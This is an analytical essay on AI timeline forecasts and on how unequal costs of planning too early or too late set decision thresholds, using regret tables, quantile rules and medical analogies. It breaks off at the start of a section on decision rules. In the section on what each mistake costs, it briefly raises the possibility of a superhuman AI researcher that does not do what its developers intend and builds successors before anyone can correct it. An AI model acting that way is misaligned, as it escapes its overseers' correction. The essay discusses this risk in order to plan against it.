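# Choosing which AI timeline to plan for when the two mistakes cost different amounts

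## Short and long AI timelines, and what each planning mistake costs

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated threshold, such as the ability to do everything a human AI researcher does. People with "short timelines" put most of that probability within the next few years, and people with "long timelines" put it a decade or several decades away. The difference matters because preparation takes time. A government that expects powerful AI in 2028 will fund different research and pass different laws from one that expects it in 2050, and each will be poorly prepared if the other is right. One of these mistakes may do more harm than the other, and in that case the best plan may not be the one that fits the most likely date.

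A forecast date means little unless the forecaster defines the milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. The researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116, 69 years later. Rewording a question without changing the definition can also move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

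The right threshold to forecast depends on the decision. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses "transformative AI", meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the global rate of technological progress. He chose it because most plans need to produce results before that point, and a plan that matures later will probably be heavily disrupted. The term is vague, so people will argue about the year in which AI crossed the line. With a more precise threshold, however, the planner would also have to forecast how long after it the important events follow. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists half a dozen things that people mean by "timelines", from the creation of a system with certain abilities to the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. For anyone building safeguards,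 the deadline is the point of no return, which could pass before the economy looks very different.

### Where the forecasts stand at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has some of the shortest timelines. In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task, and so to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. An estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, influenced them most. METR judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about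 twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, every forecast in the group had put the chance of such a large AI-driven acceleration by November below 4 percent. The group now calls for a pause in frontier development.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a much later date. It reports an April and May 2026 survey of LEAP, a standing panel that includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers. The institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of that job's useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.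 The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, said 2047.

People often quote the 2050 without its "if". Putting back the 20 percent chance of no AGI this century leaves roughly 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, so the unconditional median lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (Multiplying one panel median by another is rough, but good enough here.)

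Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the two groups. Somebody could consistently expect automated AI research in 2027 and LEAP's AGI in 2050. But AI that beats top experts at virtually every task requires more ability than LEAP's AGI, though it has no cost limit. Lifland and colleagues give it a 35 to 65 percent chance within fourteen months, while the panel's answers imply about a 20 percent chance of something easier within thirteen years. Part of the difference may be timing, since the panel answered half a year before METR's estimate. The rest is disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when the definition is the same.

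Much of the argument since November concerns the step from automated AI research to everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's estimate covers only AI research. People with long timelines usually say that the later step will stall on things an AI lab can't speed up, such as collecting data in other fields, so faster AI research is no reason for them to change their minds. Tadepalli also doubts the size of the speed-up. He calculates that if AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times faster, the company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade for frontier AI, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

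Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction. He now expects AI to take over AI research much sooner than he used to, but he has moved only moderately towards thinking that progress will then feed on itself until it reaches superintelligence, because shortages of computing power could still slow it later. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical than either. He found that the length of task AI should be able to finish at 80 percent reliability, extrapolated from benchmarks, was 33 times what OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times what Google sees.

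The case for early automation is fairly strong for AI research but much weaker for everything else, so a planner has to say which kind of automation the plan is for.

### How past forecasts have fared

If one camp had a clearly better record, a planner could follow it. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with events and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, and AI experts did better. Company leaders predicted slightly faster progress than occurred, but someone who expected the advances they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

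Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent in September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, but AI did so less than two years after the survey. Most forecasters did correctly expect little effect on GDP and employment by now.

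Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, however, found that forecasters had overestimated progress in 2025, although its author thought this gave them little reason to change their views. The results of such scoring evidently depend a lot on the period and questions chosen. Epoch's author also points out that a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI late, if they think benchmarks measure little of what counts. This limits what any such scoring can show about timelines.

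Forecasts of short timelines also have a track record. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might reach superintelligence during 2027, with enough numbers for others to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that estimate to about 75 percent. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent. They were grading their own work, but a scenario that many readers took for science fiction came closer than most expert forecasts did.

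This is a reason to adjust the experts' median forecasts earlier. Nobody can say how much earlier, because every forecast scored so far concerns benchmarks, revenue and similar measures. The forecasts that matter most for planning, those for transformative AI, can't be scored yet.

### One peak or two

Even one careful person may struggle to settle on one range of dates. Todd argues this in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which he wrote for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and updated in October 2026. His argument concerns the hazard rate, which is the chance that AI reaches the threshold in a given year if it has not done so before. Todd thinks this rate will fall, whereas many people assume it stays about level.

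AI improves because developers use more computing power ("compute") and more research labour. The compute available for AI now grows about threefold a year, partly because AI chips have taken a larger share of the most advanced chip production. They already take about half, so after one more doubling of that share, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML makes. Todd reckons that from 2029 ASML might support growth in world chip production of only 20 percent a year. If chips also improve by 30 percent a year, compute would grow by about 50 percent a year. Electricity is another limit. At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4 percent of US electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would take that to 40 percent. Growth in research labour must also slow eventually, because no profession can keep growing as fast as OpenAI, which went from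 about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. If growth in compute and labour both slow sharply, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven.

The pattern could break if AI earns enough to pay for its own next round of growth, or becomes good enough to replace the missing researchers. Progress would then continue or speed up. Todd expects it to be clear between about 2028 and 2032 whether this will happen. If AI has not started to sustain its own progress by then, the chance of arrival in each later year drops.

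*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much later advanced AI would arrive in the slow scenario. It measures progress by the "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human time, that AI completes at a given reliability. In the model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving one halves the other. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028, and AI that completes month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The paper's calendar dates are out of date because it fitted a time horizon that doubled every seven months, while Todd gives four months for the period since 2024. More importantly, it assumed that AI does not speed up its own research, which is the point in dispute, so the seven-year delay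 is an estimate for the case where bottlenecks prevent that speedup.

Does any of this give two peaks? Not by itself. The probability that AI arrives in exactly year $t$ is the hazard rate for that year times the chance of having got there without it:

$$P(t) = h_t\,(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_{t-1})$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the hazard rate is 10 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year after that. Arrival has a 41 percent chance of falling in the first five years, and then the yearly probability drops to about 1 percent and slowly declines, which gives one peak with a long tail. A second peak requires the hazard rate to rise again. If it rose to 6 percent in year sixteen, the yearly probability would jump from 1 percent to nearly 3 percent. That could happen if new chip factories and power stations came into service at about the same time, or if researchers found the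 kind of fundamental advance, like deep learning, that Todd says comes along every ten years or so. If the obstacles clear at scattered and unpredictable dates instead, the later probability is spread over many years and forms a tail rather than a second peak.

Todd's own probabilities don't settle it. 80,000 Hours offers three scenarios, on the assumption that nobody imposes a major pause:

- **Fast, 40 percent.** Transformative effects come within the next few years, perhaps as soon as 2027.
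- **Medium, 30 percent.** Progress starts to slow around 2029, but AI was close by then and gets there before 2036.
- **Long and everything else, 30 percent.** AI becomes excellent at well-defined tasks and stays poor at open-ended work, and the world looks fairly normal for decades.

He adds that these figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. If "fast" means by the end of 2029, the hazard rate is about 15 percent a year until then and about 11 percent a year from 2030 to 2035. A shift of 25 points could erase this gentle decline or make it steep. Whether there is a second peak depends on how the last 30 percent is spread, which he doesn't specify.

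Ord thinks everyone should hold a broad distribution that rises quickly to a single early peak and then falls slowly over decades. His own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval of 3 to 100 years. He argues that informed people disagree so much that a narrow range amounts to assuming one's peers are wrong, and that most of those people hold broad distributions themselves. In August, for instance, Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that by June 2027 there would be an "automated coder", meaning AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. His median was January 2030, and he gave a 90 percent chance by October 2070. Ord reproduces charts from several forecasters and finds the same shape in nearly all of them, including one that Todd drew.

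On the evidence so far, Ord's view is stronger, because the bottleneck argument supports a falling hazard rate, which produces his curve. Two peaks are still possible if someone can explain specifically what would clear the obstacles later. Most importantly for planning, both shapes put a great deal of probability before 2030 and a great deal after 2036. They differ in the years between. With two peaks, a plan built around the median date would aim at years when arrival is relatively unlikely.

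Two peaks in one person's forecast are also different from a split between two camps of forecasters. Averaging the AI Futures forecasts with LEAP's may well produce two peaks, even if no individual in either group believes in two. Some of that effect would come from combining forecasts that use different thresholds. Once the thresholds match, an outsider who can't tell which camp is right may still reasonably end up with two peaks, but these would reflect doubt about whom to trust and give no information about chips or electricity.

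### The date to predict and the date to plan for

*AI 2027* was named after the year its authors thought most likely. Their median estimates were later, which they had to explain afterwards because many readers had taken the title as a firm prediction. When a distribution is this skewed, even the most likely year can be improbable. Ord uses the example of Kokotajlo's forecast, before its November update, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. It gave 28 percent to the current US presidential term, 35 percent to the next, 13 percent to the one after and 24 percent to everything later. Planning for the next term because it is the most likely would ignore 65 percent of the probability.

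Forecasts also change faster than most plans can. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and in August it was November 2027. These are honest responses to evidence, but a three-year research programme can't change direction every quarter.

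Planners therefore have to choose which date to plan for, based on the cost of each mistake as well as the forecast. Defence planners already work this way. They prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is, as Sarma and colleagues note. Planners need both costs to calculate how likely early arrival must be before it should govern a plan.

### What each mistake costs

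If we plan for AI to arrive late and it comes early, the main danger is having nothing ready. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are under way, when only knee-jerk responses will be left. Sarma and colleagues warn that if the shortest forecasts are right, events may overtake much of the institutional preparation they recommend. Some of the damage might be permanent. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably do what its developers intend, and if such a system then builds its own successors, later corrections may come too late. Readers who think AI will stay easy to control will expect much less harm from this mistake, and that difference explains much of the disagreement over planning.

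Planning for early arrival when AI comes late does less dramatic harm than the opposite mistake, but in more ways. Some of the work is wasted because it was designed for conditions that no longer hold. Ord points out that by 2035 different companies may lead the field and the United States will have a different government. Export controls meant to hold back Chinese AI may by then have pushed China to build a strong chip industry. People who warned that AI would arrive in 2027 will lose credibility in 2028, and Ord fears that the public will dismiss their whole community, not only the prediction. Planning for early arrival also keeps people from starting long projects, such as new research fields, which can grow for decades if someone founds them in time. One participant in the dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?* argues that this is already happening, and that people working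 to reduce existential risk put too much into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years.

Late arrival is also plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents four classes of scenario for 2030, developed by the OECD and all judged plausible, and in one of them progress stalls. In the report's version, the plateau begins after 2025, which has not happened, but a later stall would do just as much harm to someone who had planned for early arrival.

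Mowshowitz writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it bets on 2027 and has no fallback in case AI takes longer.

### A running example

In a simple example with invented numbers, a foundation with a fixed budget wants the arrival of transformative AI to go well. "Early" means within a few years and "late" means after a decade or more. The example omits the years between for simplicity. The foundation can adopt an early plan, a late plan or a mixed plan that does part of each, and it scores each plan out of 100 in each future.

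A plan's regret in a given future is how much less it achieves there than the best available plan would. If AI arrives early, the early plan is best, achieving 60, so the regrets are 0 for the early plan, 60 − 0 = 60 for the late plan and 60 − 45 = 15 for the mixed plan. If AI arrives late, the late plan is best, achieving 90, so the regrets are 90 − 70 = 20 for the early plan, 0 for the late plan and 90 − 82 = 8 for the mixed plan.

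| Plan | Score if early | Score if late | Regret if early | Regret if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early plan | 60 | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Late plan | 0 | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Mixed plan | 45 | 82 | 15 | 8 |

If AI arrives early, the outcome is poor whatever the foundation does, since even the best plan scores only 60. Regret excludes this unavoidable loss and counts only the loss that a different choice would have prevented. By that measure, wrongly choosing the late plan is three times as bad as wrongly choosing the early one.

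The result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the early plan still scores 70 if AI comes late, which means that most of what the foundation prepares in a hurry stays useful. Sarma and colleagues offer some support for this, since in their experience planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work well in easier ones. A foundation that lost its credibility by rushing might score far below 70. The second assumption concerns the mixed plan. Averaging the scores of the early and late plans would give 30 if AI comes early and 80 if it comes late, but the mixed plan gets 45 and 82, so the example assumes that the first part of the money spent on each future does more good than the rest. That is plausible for a portfolio of small grants, but much less so for something that works only when complete, such as a secure data centre, where half the money might buy almost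 nothing.

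## How unequal costs change the probability needed to act

Suppose the foundation in the running example thinks AI will probably arrive late, with a 30 percent chance that it arrives early. If its only options are the early plan and the late plan, it should still choose the early one, because wrongly choosing the late plan does three times as much damage as wrongly choosing the early plan. The late plan becomes the better choice below some lower probability of early arrival, which is simple to calculate.

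### The threshold probability

Call the probability of early arrival $p$. The early plan causes regret only if AI comes late, and $C_{\text{late}}$ stands for the size of that regret. The late plan causes regret only if AI comes early, and $C_{\text{early}}$ stands for the size of that one. Weighting each regret by its probability gives an expected regret of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{late}}$ for the early plan and $p\,C_{\text{early}}$ for the late plan. The early plan is therefore better when

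$$p > \frac{C_{\text{late}}}{C_{\text{late}} + C_{\text{early}}}$$

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. The foundation's regrets are 20 and 60, so its threshold is 20/80, or 25 percent. At 30 percent, the early plan has an expected regret of 0.7 × 20 = 14 and the late plan 0.3 × 60 = 18. Comparing expected scores would give the same answer, because each plan's regret in a given future is the best score in that future minus the plan's own score.

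Doctors face this choice when a patient may have a disease, and the physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out the same rule for them. In *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010) suggest finding the two costs by asking the doctor to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret failing to treat a patient who needed treatment and how much they would regret treating one who didn't. A doctor who answers 60 and 30 should treat once the probability of disease passes 33 percent.

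The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the cost ratio from the probability at which someone would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent. He must consider a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a planner who already has a probability of early AI only has to judge whether the cost ratio is above or below the break-even value for that probability.

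| Probability of early arrival | The early plan beats the late plan if wrongly choosing the late plan is more than |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times as bad |
| 10% | 9 times as bad |
| 20% | 4 times as bad |
| 25% | 3 times as bad |
| 40% | 1.5 times as bad |
| 50% | equally bad |

$C_{\text{early}}$ should be the harm that the early plan would prevent if AI arrived early, averaged over all possible outcomes, including those that would turn out well anyway. If preparation would cut the chance of catastrophe after early arrival from 20 percent to 10 percent, $C_{\text{early}}$ is a tenth of the catastrophe's cost. Entering the full cost is an easy mistake, and it can make the threshold almost ten times too low.

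*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a related mistake in medicine. When doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a new blood clot, they count that outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the cost. A planner who defines early arrival as "AI escapes human control before 2030" makes the same mistake if the cost estimate already allows for the chance of keeping control.

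The formula also assumes that the choice of plan doesn't change $p$. This is reasonable for a small foundation, but less so for a government or a leading AI company, whose early plan might speed up or slow down AI.

### What a middle option changes

The mixed plan has a regret of 15 if AI comes early and 8 if it comes late, so its expected regret is $15p + 8(1-p) = 8 + 7p$, where $p$ is the probability that AI comes early. The late plan has a lower expected regret when $60p < 8 + 7p$, which is true when $p$ is below about 15 percent. The early plan has a lower one when $20(1-p) < 8 + 7p$, which is true when $p$ is above about 44 percent. Between those values, the mixed plan has the lowest expected regret. At 25 percent, its expected regret is 9.75, compared with 15 for each of the other two plans.

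*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) finds the same pattern when a doctor can order a test before deciding on treatment. There are then two thresholds instead of one. The doctor doesn't treat below the lower threshold, treats immediately above the upper one, and tests in between.

With a middle option, people can disagree about timelines and still agree on what to do. In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives transformative AI about a 20 percent chance of arriving within five years. Todd gives his fast scenario 40 percent. If the foundation had only two plans, the late plan would be better at Ord's probability and the early plan at Todd's. When a mixed plan is added, it is the best choice at both probabilities. One of Todd's day-to-day swings of 25 points could still move his estimate well above the range where the mixed plan is best.

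### Choosing a date to be ready by

Planners can often choose a specific date for a safeguard to be ready, such as a secure data centre or a new regulator, not just "early" or "late". Suppose each year the safeguard is late, with AI already here, costs $a$, and each year it is early costs $b$, for upkeep and for work that goes out of date before anyone needs it.

Now consider postponing the date $q$ by one month. If AI will already have arrived by then, the delay adds a month's worth of $a$. If it won't have, the delay saves a month's worth of $b$. Writing $F(q)$ for the probability that AI arrives by date $q$, postponing pays as long as $a\,F(q)$ is less than $b\,(1-F(q))$. The best date is where the two become equal:

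$$F(q) = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

A date found this way is a quantile of the timeline, the date by which AI arrives with a given probability. If the two errors cost the same, it is the median. If being late costs three times as much as being early, it is the date by which AI has a 25 percent chance of arriving. The planner then accepts a 25 percent chance of being late, because preparing even earlier would cost more in time spent ready and waiting than it would save.

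Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to stock before knowing how many people will want one. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, traces it to an 1888 paper by Edgeworth on how much cash a bank should hold against withdrawals. Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951) gave a general treatment in *Optimal Inventory Policy* and noted that "inventories" could include reserves of manpower and stand-by devices, which are close to what AI planners are trying to build. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) connects the problem to the yes-or-no threshold. When a user can choose how much protection to buy, the ratio of cost to loss determines a quantile rather than a probability.

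### How the shape of the cost matters

The quantile rule assumes that cost grows in proportion to the error, so that being four years late is twice as bad as being two years late. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, point out that under this assumption the rule works for a distribution of any shape. (Their $a$ and $b$ are the reverse of those used here.) Other assumptions about cost lead to a different date to plan for.

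If cost grows with the square of the error, the best date to plan for is the mean. Forecasters often assume squared costs, but the economist Clive Granger argued in 1969 that real costs in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and often differ depending on whether the forecast is too high or too low (*Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, cited here as Granger 2001). He suggested adding a constant to the usual forecast as a useful approximation. Thirty years later, in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* (Granger 1999), he wrote that the mean is best only in a very limited class of situations, and that forecasters generally need to supply the whole distribution.

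*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a single-number forecast can mislead badly when nobody has said which errors matter. In its simulation, a statistician who knew exactly how an asset's daily value was generated forecast the true mean each day. A "pessimist" who forecast 0.05 every day scored slightly better on average absolute error, because that measure rewards forecasting the median. Planners face the same problem when someone names a single year for AGI without saying whether it is a mode, a median or a cautious early date.

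For AI, the damage from being late may well grow faster than in proportion, since AI could spread and improve while the safeguards are missing. The economist Hal Varian introduced a cost function with this property in 1974, for assessing real estate. It is called "linex" because it is roughly linear on one side and exponential on the other. With $x$ as the number of years late (negative if early), it has the form

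$$L(x) = e^{kx} - kx - 1$$

where a larger $k$ makes the harm of lateness grow faster. For a bell-shaped timeline with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best date comes $k\sigma^2/2$ years before the mean. With $k = 0.2$, that is 2.5 years if the standard deviation is five years, and ten years if it is ten. This is an example of a more general result in Christoffersen and Diebold, that the right correction usually depends on how uncertain the forecast is. A planner whose timeline becomes wider should therefore usually aim for an earlier date, even if the mean hasn't moved. Zellner found that under linex costs even the ordinary average of a sample is a poor estimate, because another estimator does better whatever the true value is.

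### An example with two peaks

Suppose a timeline spreads half its probability evenly from the start of 2027 to the start of 2030, and the other half evenly from the start of 2036 to the start of 2046. Some experts think roughly this way. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, one consideration respondents mentioned was that AGI will arrive either soon or not for a long time.

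The mean of this timeline falls in late 2034, when AI has no chance of arriving. If being late costs three times as much as being early, the best date to be ready is the 25th percentile, in mid-2028. The table gives the expected cost of four possible dates, counting each year of being ready too early as 1.

| Date to be ready | Late year costs 3 | Late year costs 1.1 | Late year costs 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
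| Mid-2028 | 7.00 | 6.64 | 6.61 |
| Late 2029 | 7.61 | 6.32 | 6.19 |
| Late 2034 (the mean) | 12.50 | 6.56 | 5.94 |
| Mid-2036 | 14.30 | 6.67 | 5.86 |

At a ratio of three to one, planning for the mean costs almost 80 percent more than planning for mid-2028. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025), a paper on self-driving fleets, describes a driver with a similar problem. The trip takes either 1.1 or 1.9 units of time, with equal probability. Allowing for the average of 1.5 would make the driver late on half of all days, so the driver should allow 1.9 and accept arriving early on the others. Likewise, moving the AI deadline from 2031 to 2034 in this example changes how late someone will be, but not their chance of being late.

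The planner's best date also jumps, from late 2029 when a year of lateness costs 1.1 times as much as a year of earliness to mid-2036 when it costs 0.9 times as much. If the timeline were flat from 2027 to 2046, the same change in the ratio would move the date by less than a year. Here, no probability lies between the peaks, from 2030 to 2036, so the best date skips those six years when the target probability moves from just under 50 percent to just over it. If the two costs are exactly equal, every date in the gap is equally good. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) states that the newsvendor formula guarantees a single best answer only if the cumulative probability rises everywhere.

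Small changes in the forecast can also move the best date by years. When the two mistakes cost the same, lowering the probability in the early peak from 52 to 48 percent moves the best date from late 2029 to the spring of 2036, yet few forecasters could justify choosing one of those percentages over the other.

Near the jump, though, choosing the wrong side adds little to the expected cost. At a ratio of 1.1, the expected cost of preparing for mid-2036 is only about 5 percent higher than that of preparing for late 2029. But a planner who prepares for late 2029 is never more than three years late, while one who prepares for mid-2036 is more than six years late half the time. Anyone who suspects that harm grows more than proportionally with lateness has good reason to pick the earlier date when the expected costs are this close.

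The date is much more stable further from the jump. At a cost ratio of three to one, it stays in the early peak as long as that peak holds more than 25 percent of the probability. The foundation used the same threshold to choose between its early and late plans.

If the deadline is a point of no return, missing it by a month is as bad as missing it by years. Arrow and colleagues analyse the equivalent case for inventories, where any shortage brings the same penalty, whatever its size. With a fixed penalty $A$ for missing the deadline, the best date depends on the hazard rate. Postponing readiness by a year saves $b$ if AI doesn't arrive that year and loses $A$ if it does, so postponing makes sense only in years when the hazard rate is below roughly $b/A$. In the two-peaked example, the best date is the start of 2027 if missing the deadline is more than 10.5 times as bad as a year of idle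 readiness. Otherwise it is the start of 2036 or later. A date partway through the early peak, such as the mid-2028 date from the earlier calculation, is never best, because by then the planner has already run much of the risk.

A slow project can be the better choice even if it would lose all its value should transformative AI arrive first. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he treats its value as lost if transformative AI comes before then. He puts the chance of that at one in five, so the book's expected value is 80 percent of what it would otherwise be. An author should give it up only for a quicker project worth at least 80 percent as much as the book would be without that risk.

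### Splitting the effort

A planner who can divide the money between two dates often doesn't need to choose one if returns diminish, as they do in the foundation's mixed plan. Suppose a programme must spend four times as much to achieve twice as much, and results matter three times as much if AI comes early. At a 25 percent chance of early arrival, the best split is half and half. At 20 percent, work for early arrival should get 36 percent of the money, and at 30 percent it should get 62 percent. A planner who had to put everything into one plan would switch the whole budget at 25 percent, so splitting makes the decision much less sensitive to small changes in the forecast.

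Without diminishing returns, the mixed plan loses its advantage. If it scored exactly halfway between the other two plans, it could at best tie with them, and only at a probability of exactly 25 percent. Splitting is harmful if the work has a minimum useful scale, as with a doctorate, where completing half qualifies a person for little. If the mixed plan scored only 10 for early arrival and 80 for late, its expected regret at 25 percent would be 20, compared with 15 for either of the other plans.

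A community can prepare for both early and late arrival of advanced AI, even when each member has to choose one. One researcher can finish a doctorate while another works on safeguards for next year's models. As a hedge, Ord recommends that governments, academia and civil society lean somewhat further towards early arrival than the raw probabilities suggest. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging to betting on early arrival, though he admits that it is hard to see all the work being done.

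AI developers can also avoid picking a date by keeping usable safeguards ready at all times. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, assumes that a broad range of timelines is plausible, including AGI before the end of the decade. It concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach to safety, one they could put in place if AGI arrived soon. This hedge works well when a basic version of a safeguard already gives some protection and developers can improve it later.

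### When the costs are as uncertain as the forecast

A fair objection to all these rules is that they set the threshold using another unknown, the cost of being unprepared for transformative AI. Nobody has observed that cost, and if the estimates of it are guesses, the threshold is also a guess.

A planner who is uncertain about the costs can still use the rule by averaging them. Suppose the regret of wrongly choosing the late plan is equally likely to be 20 or 100. Its average is 60, so the threshold is still 25 percent. Averaging the thresholds instead would give the wrong answer. The two possible regrets give thresholds of 50 and 17 percent, which average 33 percent, and a planner who used that figure would wait too long to act.

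A bigger problem is that people may misjudge the two costs in a consistent direction. Sarma and colleagues set out the usual case for preparing early: the harm from being unprepared would be severe and easy to blame on someone, while preparing too soon would still leave a country with better testing facilities and more trained people. They also give the opposing case, that the money could have gone to present problems or useful applications of AI. People tend to give these losses too little weight because they are diffuse and delayed. If so, planners will overestimate the cost ratio and set their thresholds too low. People who already wanted to prepare early also have a motive to accept a low threshold.

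The best reply to the objection is to report how much the relative costs of the two mistakes can vary without changing the choice. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* does this for a diagnostic model, focusing on threshold probabilities from 5 to 30 percent. A 5 percent threshold means treating a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and a 30 percent threshold means treating it as about 2.3 times as bad. Over most of that range, the model did better than referring every sample or none, so doctors who weigh the two errors very differently could still agree to use it.

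Suppose the foundation faces a 40 percent probability of early arrival. The mixed plan then has an expected regret of 10.8. It beats the late plan as long as the late plan's regret in an early arrival is above 27, well below the estimate of 60. It beats the early plan only if the early plan's regret in a late arrival is above 18, and the estimate is 20. If hurried preparation turned out to be slightly more useful in the long run, scoring 73 instead of 70, the early plan would win. The foundation should therefore study how much of its early work would still be useful in fifteen years, rather than argue about how bad it would be to be caught unprepared.

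Arrow and colleagues suggest another check. They thought that, outside business, people can estimate the penalty for running short only roughly, so it helps to work out the probability of shortage that each estimate implies. If demand is bell-shaped and the penalty is fixed, a penalty 100 times the cost of stocking one more unit implies accepting a 0.3 percent chance of running out, and a penalty 10 times that cost implies about 5 percent. An AI planner can do the same with the quantile rule. If they say that being a year late is 99 times as bad as being a year early, they should be ready by the date at which AI has a 1 percent chance of having arrived. Ord's timeline puts 10 percent on the first three years, so for him that date would probably be less than a year away. A planner who thinks it absurd to be ready that early doesn't really believe that being late is 99 times as bad.

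Sometimes the plausible costs still fall on both sides of the break-even point after these checks. The planner then can't choose by comparing expected losses, and needs either better evidence or a decision rule that relies less on numerical estimates.

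## Decision rules for when no single probability can be trusted

A planner who compares expected losses needs a probability of early arrival, and some people doubt that anyone can supply one. Policy analysts call it "deep uncertainty" when experts can list the possible futures but can't agree on how probable each one is. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical study of planning under deep uncertainty, describes several levels of uncertainty. At the mildest level, statistics capture the uncertainty well. At a deeper level, analysts can describe scenarios but can't attach probabilities to them, and at the deepest they don't know what they are missing. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level between statistics and bare scenarios, for cases where the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no single figure.

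AI timelines seem to belong there. Ord and Todd give very different probabilities, 20 percent and 40 percent, but neither would accept 1 percent or 99 percent. A rule that ignores probabilities therefore discards information the planner has. There are several such rules, though, and they are simple enough to try on the foundation's three plans.

### Five rules, three plans

Maximin picks the plan whose worst outcome is best. The foundation's worst scores are 60 for the early plan, 0 for the late plan and 45 for the mixed plan, so maximin picks the early plan. The statistician Abraham Wald thought this rule reasonable when nobody knows the probabilities. His colleague Leonard Savage called it "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 and objected that a person who follows it may go on acting in complete ignorance, however much evidence comes in. For instance, the foundation would still choose the early plan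 if new evidence cut the chance of early arrival to one in a thousand, because early arrival would still be possible.

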